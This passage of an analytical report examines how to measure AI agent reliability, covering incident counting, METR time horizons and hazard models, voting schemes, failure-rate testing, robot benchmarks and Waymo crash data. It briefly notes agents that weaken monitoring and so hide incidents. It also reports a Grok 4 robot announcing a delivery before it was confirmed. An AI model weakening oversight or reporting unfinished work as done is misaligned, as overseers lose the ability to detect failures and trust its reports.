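where N is the number of runs, r the share in which something goes wrong, and d the share of those failures that somebody detects and discloses. Reports of incidents give only I.

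The number of reported incidents can therefore rise even as agents become safer. The Rundown AI reports that the time OpenAI's agents run each day per researcher has grown elevenfold. If the number of runs also grew elevenfold, each run became half as likely to cause an incident, and better monitoring doubled the share of incidents that became public, reported incidents would still rise elevenfold.

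A falling count can be just as misleading. The wiki case became public without OpenAI's help, so d was below 1, and agents that weaken monitoring lower d further. The unit of counting is also unclear, since the July attack involved hundreds of agents and could count as one incident or as hundreds of failures.

For readers to calculate an incident rate, a company would have to publish its incidents along with how much use those incidents came from, as reliability engineers recommend. OpenAI already measures something close to this for its researchers, who in mid-August were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. But that figure cannot be used to calculate a rate for California's 80 incidents, because those happened in testing environments and the workdays come from ordinary research.

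Incidents show how serious the consequences of a failure can be, which success rates do not measure. After the July attack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

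## Whether errors add up over long tasks, and how rare failures are measured

A common argument against giving agents long tasks is that small errors multiply. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p regardless of the others, and a single mistake ruins the result. The agent then finishes correctly with probability p^n. An agent that gets 85% of steps right completes a ten-step task 20% of the time, and one that gets 99% right completes a hundred-step task 37% of the time.

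By the same arithmetic, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has an even chance of completing 693. A benchmark of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, although the agent could now do tasks ten times as long. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue that short benchmarks can therefore give a false impression that progress is slowing.

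Real tasks are rarely this simple, because some steps are much harder than others and an agent that notices a mistake can often repair it.

### A constant risk for every minute of work

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's results. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, supposed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, however far it has got. He measured the minutes in human working time, as METR does. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

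2^(−t/h).

Ord calls h the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. He thought this pattern fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did, though he had not tested it formally. He took the pattern to suggest that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

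GPT-5's results from August 2025 show what the model predicts. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. With a constant risk and the same 50% horizon, the others would be

t₈₀ = 137 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 44 minutes

t₉₉ = 137 × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 ≈ 2 minutes.

METR's logistic curve has a second parameter, the slope β, so it can pass through both of METR's estimates. They imply a slope of 0.565, and since the odds of success at 99% are 99 to 1,

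t₉₉ = 137 × 2^(−ln 99 / 0.565) ≈ 0.49 minutes,

or about half a minute. GPT-5 therefore did worse on short tasks than a constant risk would predict. It also did better on long ones. On an eight-hour task, the constant-risk model gives it a 9% chance and the logistic curve gives it 26%.

### Easy and hard tasks in one average

The mismatch could arise because some tasks are riskier per minute than others, as Ord noted in a footnote. Suppose GPT-5 has a half-life of 35 minutes on the harder half of tasks and 22 hours on the easier half. On 25-minute tasks, it would succeed on 61% of the hard ones and 99% of the easy ones, which averages 80%. On 137-minute tasks, it would succeed on 7% of the hard ones and 93% of the easy ones, which averages 50%. Both averages match METR's estimates, even though the risk within every task is constant. The mixture also resembles GPT-5's actual record on tasks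 near its horizon, where it always solved about a third of the tasks and never solved another third.

Another possible explanation is that the risk falls as an agent gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how the failure rate of a component changes with age. In the notation used here, the chance of success is

2^(−(t/h)^k).

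The risk of failure stays constant over time if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for METR's human contractors. Ord was persuaded and withdrew his constant-risk hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

The table gives GPT-5's horizons under each assumption. All four curves have the same 50% horizon of 137 minutes.

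| Assumption | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon | Success on an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 44 minutes | 2 minutes | 12 seconds | 9% |
| Half easy tasks, half hard | 25 minutes | 1 minute | 6 seconds | 39% |
| METR's logistic curve | 25 minutes | 29 seconds | 2 seconds | 26% |
| Weibull curve (k = 0.67) | 25 minutes | 14 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 20% |

The last three curves agree at 50% and 80%, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of four. The difference can be larger when researchers fit the curves to all the tasks. According to Ord, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is then a twentieth of the logistic curve's. The data do not show which of the two is right, since Hamilton compared them on 14 models and found that each fitted better for seven. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he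 calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

These 99% figures are all estimates from curves whose shape depends mostly on tasks of other lengths. METR's first suite had only 66 tasks that take a person 30 seconds or less, too few to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 3% one. The nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is another reason for caution. If a two-minute task is almost as hard for an agent as a half-hour one, GPT-5's success rate at two minutes may not have been far above 80%, while the constant-risk model's estimate is 99%.

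The same uncertainty affects newer models. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and its curve has one of these four shapes, its 99% horizon is between 4 and 35 minutes. That range includes both answering an email and writing a short report.

Even the mismatch between 25 and 44 minutes is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's 80% horizon ran from 8 to 65 minutes, which includes both figures. In March, METR (2026) also corrected an error in its fitting method that had made every curve too shallow and had generally lowered the 80% horizons. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* refits METR's older data, though not with METR's exact procedure, and gets a slope of 0.77 for GPT-5 in METR's formula. With a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, that slope would put the 80% horizon at 39 minutes and the 99% horizon at about 2 minutes, which is almost exactly what Ord's original model predicts.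 But the fit behind the human-relative horizon left the slope at 0.58, so the size of the mismatch depends on the data and the method.

### What repeated runs add

A curve of success against task length cannot show whether the risk of failure falls as an agent works through a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that tasks with falling, constant or rising risk can all produce the same shallow logistic curve if the tasks differ from one another in the right way. Hamilton's low values of k are therefore compatible with a risk that stays constant within each task.

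Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the risk of failure per minute is constant. If it is, the chance of completing a one-hour task twice in a row (pass^2) should equal the chance of completing a two-hour task of the same kind once. This holds even if some tasks are riskier than others, as long as the short and long tasks have the same mix of risks. If the risk falls as a task goes on, two one-hour successes should be less likely than one two-hour success.

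In METR's data, the leading models were typically about as likely to succeed twice at a task as to succeed once at a task 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. Two successes were therefore more likely than one success at a task twice as long. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs of the same task in METR's data ended the same way every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

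This result could mean that the risk of failure rises during a task, which would happen if early mistakes caused later ones. It could also mean that the difficulty of tasks for agents increases faster than the time people need to complete them. In that case, most long tasks are either within an agent's ability or beyond it, and chance slips matter less than the argument from multiplying errors suggests. METR's data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Testing them would require giving agents shorter and longer versions of the same task and running each version many times.

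The result also depends on which tasks the analysis includes. In the newer release of METR's data, none of the ten leading models differed clearly from constant risk when the analysis used only tasks that people had timed. The evidence for rising risk is therefore not yet strong, although the evidence for falling risk that convinced Ord is weak.

### Repairing mistakes and repeating them

Estimating an agent's chance of finishing a task by multiplying the success rates of its steps assumes that no mistake is ever repaired. On that assumption, an agent that makes a mistake on 1% of its steps has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. If it notices and repairs 90% of those mistakes, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and its chance rises to 90%. On long tasks, noticing and repairing mistakes can help as much as making a tenth as many.

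Kwa and colleagues found some improvement in this ability between GPT-4 and o1, and people may be better still. METR's contractors succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant risk of failure would reduce that to about 6% at 12 hours, but Ord points out that they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. He suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, but also that the average may combine strong and weak contractors, the same problem of mixed groups that affects the curves for agents.

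Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning by giving models the knowledge and the plan for a long task, so that the models only had to carry it out. Models became more likely to make a mistake when the text they were working from contained their own earlier mistakes, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. The length of the text alone did not explain this. Making the model larger did not reduce the effect, but letting the model reason before answering reduced it and also allowed the model to complete much longer tasks in one go.

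Self-conditioning does not affect the formula p^n, which counts a task as failed at the first mistake. It matters for agents that could otherwise recover, because the first mistake makes another more likely while they are repairing the damage. This gives some support to the view that the set-up is to blame, since a harness might prevent some later errors by removing failed attempts from the model's working text or starting a fresh session after a mistake. The finding may matter less for the newest agents, which usually reason before they act.

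### Voting on a million steps

A suitable set-up can almost completely stop errors from accumulating. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A model with 99.99% accuracy per move would make about 100 mistakes on average over that many moves.

MAKER breaks the task into tiny steps and asks a model for the next step several times. It accepts an answer only when that answer is k votes ahead of the others. If the model gives the right answer with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

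1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

The table applies this formula to a model that is right 99% of the time.

| Required lead | Chance of a wrong decision on one step | Chance of a million steps without error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 votes | 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 votes | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Reaching a four-vote lead takes slightly more than four answers per step on average. Each vote added to the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely, so the lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. By the paper's calculations, voting remains practical for a million steps even when the model is wrong almost one time in ten.

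The method needs a task that can be divided into small steps, each with a right answer. The Tower of Hanoi is ideal because a simple known procedure solves it. Preparing a company's accounts is harder to divide, since part of the job is deciding what the steps are. Unlike retries with a checker, voting doesn't require anyone to recognise the right answer, but the model has to give that answer more often than any other. If it misreads a rule in the same way most of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

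Shared misunderstandings of this kind are a concern. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents using the same model tended to fail together, and warn that multiplying the reliabilities of components is invalid in such cases. Voting can therefore keep random slips from adding up over a long task, but it doesn't fix errors that arise because the model doesn't understand the task.

### Twelve hours with feedback

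Agents do better on some tasks when they work longer. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) contains 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task, and agents could work on each for at least 12 hours.

The agents could get feedback by running tests or simulations in their own workspace without limit, or by submitting work to a separate judge, which checked it against hidden criteria and returned a score, a verdict or a diagnosis. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made three attempts at each task. The researchers also scored the work at regular intervals without telling the agents the results.

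Average scores kept rising through the 12 hours. They closely followed the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β),

where t is now the time the agent has worked, S_max is the highest score it would eventually reach, and t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of that. A curve fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the rest to within one point on a 100-point scale. The pattern continued in longer trials of up to 72 hours, though those covered only 18 tasks and two models.

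These curves cannot show errors accumulating, because S(t) is the best score the agent has reached by time t. If an agent ruins its work in the tenth hour, its score stays where it was in the ninth. Progress on individual tasks included long plateaus, setbacks and sudden breakthroughs.

A rising curve doesn't prove that an agent is learning either. Imagine an agent that submits one random piece of work per hour, with every score from 0 to 100 equally likely. Its expected best score after n hours is

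100 × n/(n + 1) = 100 / (1 + 1/n),

which is exactly the *EdgeBench* curve with t_mid and β both equal to 1. The agent would average 50 after one hour and 92 after twelve without learning anything. Better evidence comes from a comparison in which agents that kept working on the same attempt did better than agents that repeatedly started again. This suggests that they used what they had learned from earlier failures, and that the experience was worth more than a fresh start.

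*EdgeBench* is thus good evidence that long runs can improve work that someone can score repeatedly. In most of its tasks, a bad attempt only wastes time. The benchmark is much weaker evidence about an agent that has to manage a live database for 12 hours, because the user cannot keep the best version and ignore everything that happened afterwards. Most jobs also lack a judge that compares each draft with the hidden criteria for success.

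### How many runs it takes to show a low failure rate

A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know how often it fails, however the failures arise. Success in every run of a short trial is weak evidence. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is

(1 − f)^n.

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below f, a tester needs roughly 3/f runs with no failures. A system that failed at rate f would have less than a 5% chance of getting through that many runs without failing.

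| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |

The Princeton University group's published airline results appear to come from 78 runs per model. If an agent had no serious violations in 78 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as 3.8%.

An agent that meets the required standard can still fail the trial, and it has to be well above the standard to have a good chance of passing. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, would complete 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. At 0.1%, it would pass 74% of the time.

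These numbers are correct only if the grader detects every failure. If it misses half of them, 299 apparently clean runs show only that the failure rate is below about 2%. A programming test that doesn't check for security faults could miss them all, however many runs it includes.

Direct testing becomes impractical for very rare and serious failures. Showing that an agent causes a disaster in fewer than one in a million runs would take about three million runs without one, and the developer would probably have replaced the model before the test ended. Makers of self-driving cars face a similar problem when they use miles driven as evidence of safety. Pan and colleagues suggest adapting accelerated testing, in which engineers use harsh conditions to provoke failures sooner. For an agent, these could be hostile inputs or injected errors. This is a good way to discover how an agent fails, but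 testers can use it to estimate the failure rate under normal conditions only if they know how much the harsh conditions raise that rate.

### Three hundred runs of one task

Three hundred runs of a single refund request would show that an agent can handle that request. They would reveal little about how often it fails on refunds in general, because every run depends on the same wording, records and model knowledge. Independent evidence requires different tasks drawn from the work the agent will do.

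Survey statisticians have a rough formula for how much information related observations contain. If a tester runs each task m times, for N runs in total, and the correlation between runs of the same task is ρ, the runs are worth about as much as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. GPT-5's record near its horizon gives an idea of how large ρ can be. If it always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third and has even odds on the rest, ρ is 2/3. Ten runs of each of 30 tasks make 300 runs, but they are worth only about 43 independent ones. Even with unlimited repetition, those 30 tasks could never be worth more than 45. The correlation may be different on easier tasks, where failures are rare, so a tester would have to estimate it for the job in question.

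Repeating tasks is still useful because it helps show whether failures come from a few impossible tasks or from occasional slips on many. A tester who runs 300 different tasks once each gets a good estimate of the overall failure rate but cannot tell which of these is happening. A buyer may need to know, as with the steady and erratic agents described earlier. With a fixed budget, testing many tasks a few times each is usually a sensible compromise.

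Runs of an agent can also depend on each other when they happen at the same time, for example if a server fault spoils several at once. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* looked for extra agreement between runs that METR had started together and found none on average, but simulations showed the check would usually miss a moderate correlation.

### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

METR has published no 99% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues could not confidently measure one even at 95%. One of the method's main developers wrote in a January 2026 METR note that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, which agrees with the 299 runs in the table above. With one band for each doubling from one minute to 16 hours, that comes to about 3,000 tasks, while METR's suite at the time had only about 170.

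The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them are impossible or have a faulty grader, a perfect agent scores 98% at every task length, and its estimated 99% horizon is zero. Audits of programming benchmarks have found serious faults in far more than 2% of tasks, and even careful human reviewers would struggle to meet this standard.

A few failures on very easy tasks can distort METR's published horizons. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every task under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. But its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The logistic curve allows almost no failures on very short tasks, so the real failures had made the fit shallower, which raised the success rate it predicted on long tasks.

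METR therefore tried a version of the curve with a success ceiling of 99.5%, partly because some research suggests that people fail at trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. This version predicted unseen results about as well as the ordinary curve. If agents have such a ceiling, they have no 99.9% horizon, because they would fail even the shortest task once in 200 attempts.

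## Whether success on a computer carries over to robots

Nearly all the agents described so far worked only on computers, and in Project Vend people did the physical work. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the same models on controlling robots in places such as offices, homes, food courts and factories. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as models trained specially for robots, but no system fully completed more than 13% of the tasks in any of six categories. By contrast, Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271 million miles by June 2026, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so software can be reliable in at least one physical job. How well success on a computer predicts success in other physical jobs depends on what changes between the test and the real task.

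### From camera images to movements

Many general-purpose robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Roboticists call a trained controller like this a policy. Developers usually start with a model that already connects images with text, then train it on demonstrations, in which a person operates the robot remotely while software records the images and movements.

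*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these policies in detail. The simulated robot has a wheeled base, two arms, and cameras on its head and wrists. The policy receives three images, the robot's joint positions and a learned code for the task instead of the written instruction that most VLAs use. A vision-language model processes these inputs, then a smaller network, the action expert, produces the next 30 movements together as a "chunk". Each movement is a list of 21 numbers that control the base, torso, arms and grippers. After the robot carries out part of a chunk, it takes new images and the policy produces a new chunk.

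The action expert learns by removing noise. During training, the software mixes a recorded chunk of movements a with random numbers ε:

x = (1 − t)a + tε,

where t is between 0 and 1 and sets the amount of noise. The network receives x, t and information about the scene, and learns to predict ε − a, the direction from the recorded movements to the noise. To act, the policy starts with pure noise (t = 1) and takes a few steps in the opposite direction until t reaches 0. This method can handle situations with several good movements. If half the demonstrations pass a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that predicted the average would drive the robot's hand into the cup.

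A general language model can also control a robot through tools, for example by requesting a photo and then ordering a movement. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on MIT's website, lists the usual objections: language models are too slow, are bad at spatial reasoning, and don't understand physical causes well enough. It argues that these limits are "starting to melt away" with models such as Fable and Astra.

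### What a simulator makes easier

Researchers test many policies in simulators because trials are cheap and every policy can start from the same state. But simulators calculate friction and contact with simplified formulas that don't exactly match how real towels and sticky drawers behave. The simulated lighting and cameras change only if a programmer changes them, and the motors never wear out. After a failed attempt, the software immediately restores everything, including anything the robot broke.

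People have to reset the scene and prevent damage when they test real robots. Nguyen and colleagues hired up to 30 full-time operators to run trials, judge the results and prepare the next attempt. For safety reasons, the researchers stopped testing one policy on a drawer after one trial and another on a microwave after nine.

A simulation can also be paused while the robot's software calculates. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026), an annual contest in simulated housework, runs at 30 steps per simulated second, and its rules allow an average of one real second per step. In the longest task, about 22 minutes of simulated housework can therefore take nearly 11 hours of real time.

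Language models do much better with extra time. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), Astra never succeeded at pouring liquid into a cup within the normal step limit. With up to ten times as many steps, it succeeded 80% of the time, but the recorded time rose from 92 to 339 minutes. Delays that long would rule out time-sensitive kitchen tasks, such as handling a pan of hot oil.

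### Small changes to a familiar scene

Policies can fail even in simulation. LIBERO is a widely used benchmark in which a simulated robot arm moves household objects. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that its test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except that the objects' starting positions differ by amounts too small to see. Policies that scored above 90% fell to nearly zero when the researchers moved the objects further or changed the task.

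The policies seemed to be repeating memorised movements. When the researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, a policy told to pick up the dressing picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle entirely, it grasped at the empty spot. It also made almost the same movements when the instruction was replaced with "xxx". The newest policy in the study, π0.5, did somewhat better. It succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks with moved objects, while the two older policies scored zero.

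In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied LIBERO's tasks by changing one kind of condition at a time. Their benchmark has 10,030 variants, according to *DIVA* (2026). The table compares two of the ten models they tested with a newer one from *ΔWAM* (2026).

| What changed | π0 (2025 test) | OpenVLA-OFT (2025 test) | ΔWAM (2026 test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position or view | 15.8% | 59.7% | 60.9% |
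| Robot's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 96.2% |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 91.2% |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Layout of objects | 70.4% | 77.1% | 58.4% |

Without any changes, π0 scored 94.2% and OpenVLA-OFT 97.1%. The 2026 model performs far better than they do with a different starting pose, but worse than both when objects are added or moved. These changes are common in homes, where people rarely put a cup back in exactly the same place.

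The good results for reworded instructions are partly misleading. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup used in training, its success rate fell almost to zero. Rewording did little harm partly because the model ignored the wording. Such a model would score well on a robustness measure that only compares accuracy before and after rewording, as the Princeton group's does.

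Developers can fix some of these weaknesses once they know about them. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a policy's success rate fell from 91.1% to 16.8% when the camera moved. A policy trained on the same scenes rendered from other viewpoints reached 87.2% on the tests with a moved camera. But such training only prepares a policy for changes that somebody thought to include, and new viewpoints are much easier to produce in a simulator than in a real home.

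### A hundred simulated household tasks

The BEHAVIOR Challenge tests longer tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The 100 tasks take place in seven simulated settings, and teams can train on 20,000 human demonstrations. A run counts as a full success only if it meets every goal within 1.5 times the average human time.

In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, the winner's full-success rate on hidden tests rose from 12.4% in 2025 (*Challenge Leaderboard*, 2025) to 48.2% in 2026 (He, Ye and colleagues, *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*, 2026). The two figures aren't directly comparable because the 2025 contest had only 50 tasks. On public test versions of those 50 tasks, the system that came second in 2026, which He, Ye and colleagues describe, succeeded 38.1% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the 2025 winner. It also had a tighter time limit, so the improvement is real and large. Larchenko's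 team, which won in 2025, also improved its policy but finished ninth in 2026.

The same results show how much a system's score depends on which attempts it includes. The system built by He and colleagues succeeded 40.9% of the time in ordinary evaluations, but 79.5% when they took the best result for each starting set-up from all their past evaluations. They call the higher figure an optimistic upper bound, and the contest forbids teams from submitting results chosen this way. The gap between the two figures resembles the one between an agent's average success rate and its pass@k, except that the system also changed between evaluations.

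Success rates may also be lower on hidden tests. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports 45.4% success on the public versions of the tasks. A method with the same name scored 32.0% on the hidden versions, although the two configurations may have differed.

General language models can beat specially trained policies on some of these tasks. Larchenko and colleagues gave 14 tasks to a GPT-6 Astra agent, which earned an average partial-credit score of 0.639 out of 1, compared with 0.108 for their own policy. They picked those tasks because Astra did better on them in trials, so the comparison favours Astra. Astra was also slow and expensive. A paper by He and colleagues cites another team whose Astra-based system completed 37% of the 100 tasks, with one attempt at each. Including preparation, each task took an average of more than 400 minutes and 70 million tokens (the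 small pieces of text and images that models process).

Astra also leads on *Embodied First Exam* (2026), which combines 22 sets of robot tests, but it solves only a third of the tests in the standard setting. Retrying helps little on some long robot tasks. On *Embodied Playground* (2026), second attempts succeeded after only 27 of Astra's 336 first-attempt failures, so most of those failures seem to come from something the agent could not do rather than from occasional slips.

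Policies can be very reliable on narrow tasks. The winning entry in another contest, the RoboEval Challenge, succeeded in 99.3% of runs (Larchenko 2026, *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning*). The organisers tested it on 1,000 unpublished random seeds per task, each of which fixes the starting conditions of a run, so memorising the published set-ups can't explain the score. But the tasks were known in advance, and the policy had learned them by trial and error.

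### Blind trials on real robots

Policies are hard to compare on real robots because laboratories have different tables, lighting and objects. Researchers can send their policies to a shared site, where staff test them all on the same robots. This makes comparisons fairer, but a policy may do well there only because it suits that site.

In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at seven academic institutions chose their own tasks and surroundings. They ran two robot control policies one after the other under the same conditions, without knowing which was which, and recorded which did better. More than 600 such comparisons of seven policies gave a more accurate ranking than conventional testing at a single site. All the trials used one type of robot arm.

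RoboColosseum uses a similar method on a much larger scale. Over 41 days in September and October 2026, operators made 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites. They tested five VLAs and three general language models on a small low-cost arm, a research arm, a two-armed robot and a humanoid. Operators made up tasks from whatever objects were available and rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10.

A policy given easier tasks would look better than it is, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate ability and difficulty together. If θ is a policy's ability and b a task's difficulty, the chance of success is

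p = σ(θ − b),

where σ is the same function as in METR's time horizon. RoboColosseum infers a task's difficulty from the operators' ratings and from how often policies succeed. If both policies fail a task, the estimate of its difficulty rises.

The general language models made more progress than the VLAs in 394 of 901 direct comparisons and less in 265, with the rest tied. On average, Opus 5.5 and Astra completed 11 to 12 percentage points more of a task than their opponents, while Grok 4.7 completed 7.5 points less. This is good evidence that some of the ability that lets models succeed on computers carries over to robots.

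Reliability on computer tasks did not carry over to robots. Across all systems, 30.7% of attempts succeeded on tasks rated 1 to 4 for difficulty, and 0.4% succeeded on tasks rated 9 or 10. Even the top-ranked robot may fail nearly every time. MolmoAct2, the best vision-language-action model in the comparisons, fully completed only 6 to 13% of its tasks, depending on the category.

### The effect of practice in the same place

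Policies did much better after training for a particular task and place. In a separate part of RoboColosseum, each of the five VLAs learned from 100 demonstrations per task, recorded at the test site on the same type of robot. The best policy then succeeded 82.4% of the time on the small arm, 84.0% on the research arm and 93.6% on the two-armed robot. Each figure is an average over five tasks with 25 trials each, which is too few trials to show that failures are rare.

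These results suggest that unfamiliar conditions cause many of the failures that people might blame on the move from simulation to reality.

| | Familiar task and scene | Changed or new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 94% (π0 on LIBERO) | 16% (π0 with the camera moved) |
| Real robots | 84 to 94% (π0.5 after 100 demonstrations, on two robots) | At most 13% in any category (all systems) |

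The rows use different models and tasks, so the table can't measure how much harder real tasks are than simulated ones. But success falls steeply from left to right in both rows, and much less from top to bottom. A simulated score may help predict how well a real robot will do the same job in a similar place, but be of very little use for predicting the performance of one that has to work anywhere.

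Even a fixed job can be hard to learn. Given the same demonstrations on the research arm, LingBot-VLA v2 always opened a drawer but never put a marker in a holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but succeeded with the marker 88% of the time. The policies' rankings also changed from robot to robot, with an agreement of 0.24 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). A buyer therefore can't assume that the best policy for one robot is the best for another.

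No policy completed any of the five tasks on the humanoid, although people wearing a virtual-reality headset had used the same robot to record the demonstrations. By the earlier standard of whether a competent person with the same equipment would also have failed, the failures were due to the policies, not the robot's body.

### A robot asked to pass the butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from Andon Labs, tests language models on a household errand that doesn't require dexterity. The model steers a small wheeled robot with tools for driving, taking photos, viewing a map and sending messages. It has to find the bag that probably contains butter, notice that its user has moved, and wait until someone has taken the delivery. The researchers ran each of the six tasks five times per model.

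The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the runs. Three people who controlled the robot with the same tools averaged 95%, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance. No model ever noticed that the user was missing and asked where they were. Grok 4 announced one delivery and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have confirmed picking up the butter. In another trial, a model drove the robot closer to some stairs to photograph them for a warning, and the robot fell off the edge.

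These models are now more than a year old. RoboColosseum shows that newer models can compete with specialised policies at handling objects, but its tasks don't directly test whether a robot notices an empty chair. The Butter-Bench failures resemble those of the customer-service and office agents that didn't ask for missing information, which suggests that some faults will carry over to robots along with the abilities.

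### Videos and remote control

Optimists often cite videos of robots, and some recent ones are impressive. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist describes a series of challenges he set, which robots met within months. He had thought inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of touch, but robots from Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0.5, did both using only cameras. He says a person typically has to operate the robot through a task hundreds of times before a model learns it.

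A video of such a demonstration proves that a robot can do the task but doesn't show how often it succeeds. A robot that succeeds 13% of the time has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.87^20), and one success is enough to make the video. A long unedited recording is better evidence, and a record of every attempt, including each time a person stepped in, is better still. For a warehouse robot, those interventions would be counted per hour or per thousand parcels.

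A viewer also needs to know whether a person is controlling the robot. Developers collect training data by having people operate robots remotely, so there is plenty of footage of robots carrying out tasks this way. The footage can show that the hardware is capable, as the humanoid demonstrations did, but not whether the robot can do the tasks on its own.

Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on data from many robots and from the web to help it work in unfamiliar homes. On RoboColosseum, a demanding test of this ability, π0.5 scored no higher than 13% without training on the specific task. Nguyen and colleagues used versions trained on public data for each type of robot, so the company's own robots may do better.

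### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the clearest example of robots that have become reliable in public. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, delivers more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 11 American cities, according to the industry group NetChoice. Its crash record covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and the company compares it with an estimate of the crashes human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas.

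| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Waymo's cars were involved in about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The counts include crashes that were other people's fault. Waymo's advantage was largest at junctions, where it had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles. It was smaller for front-to-rear collisions (48% fewer), which made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

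Waymo published this comparison itself, and its figures for human drivers rest on several assumptions. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported. It makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, and its advantage in those is at least as large, so the correction can't explain the result. Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and leaves motorways out of the human figures.

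The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion with its own method. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles and counts crashes serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68% lower than human drivers' rate in the same places. Waymo lists IIHS's chief research officer among its research partners, but the agreement between the two analyses still makes a large error less likely.

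Crash rates measure safety rather than whether trips succeed, so they leave out a car that stops in the road and blocks traffic without hitting anything. Waymo also has staff who can advise a car remotely in unclear situations, such as a blocked road, while the software keeps driving. Relying on this help may make a car less autonomous, but it is safer than proceeding on a guess. The crash rates therefore reflect the cars and their human support together.

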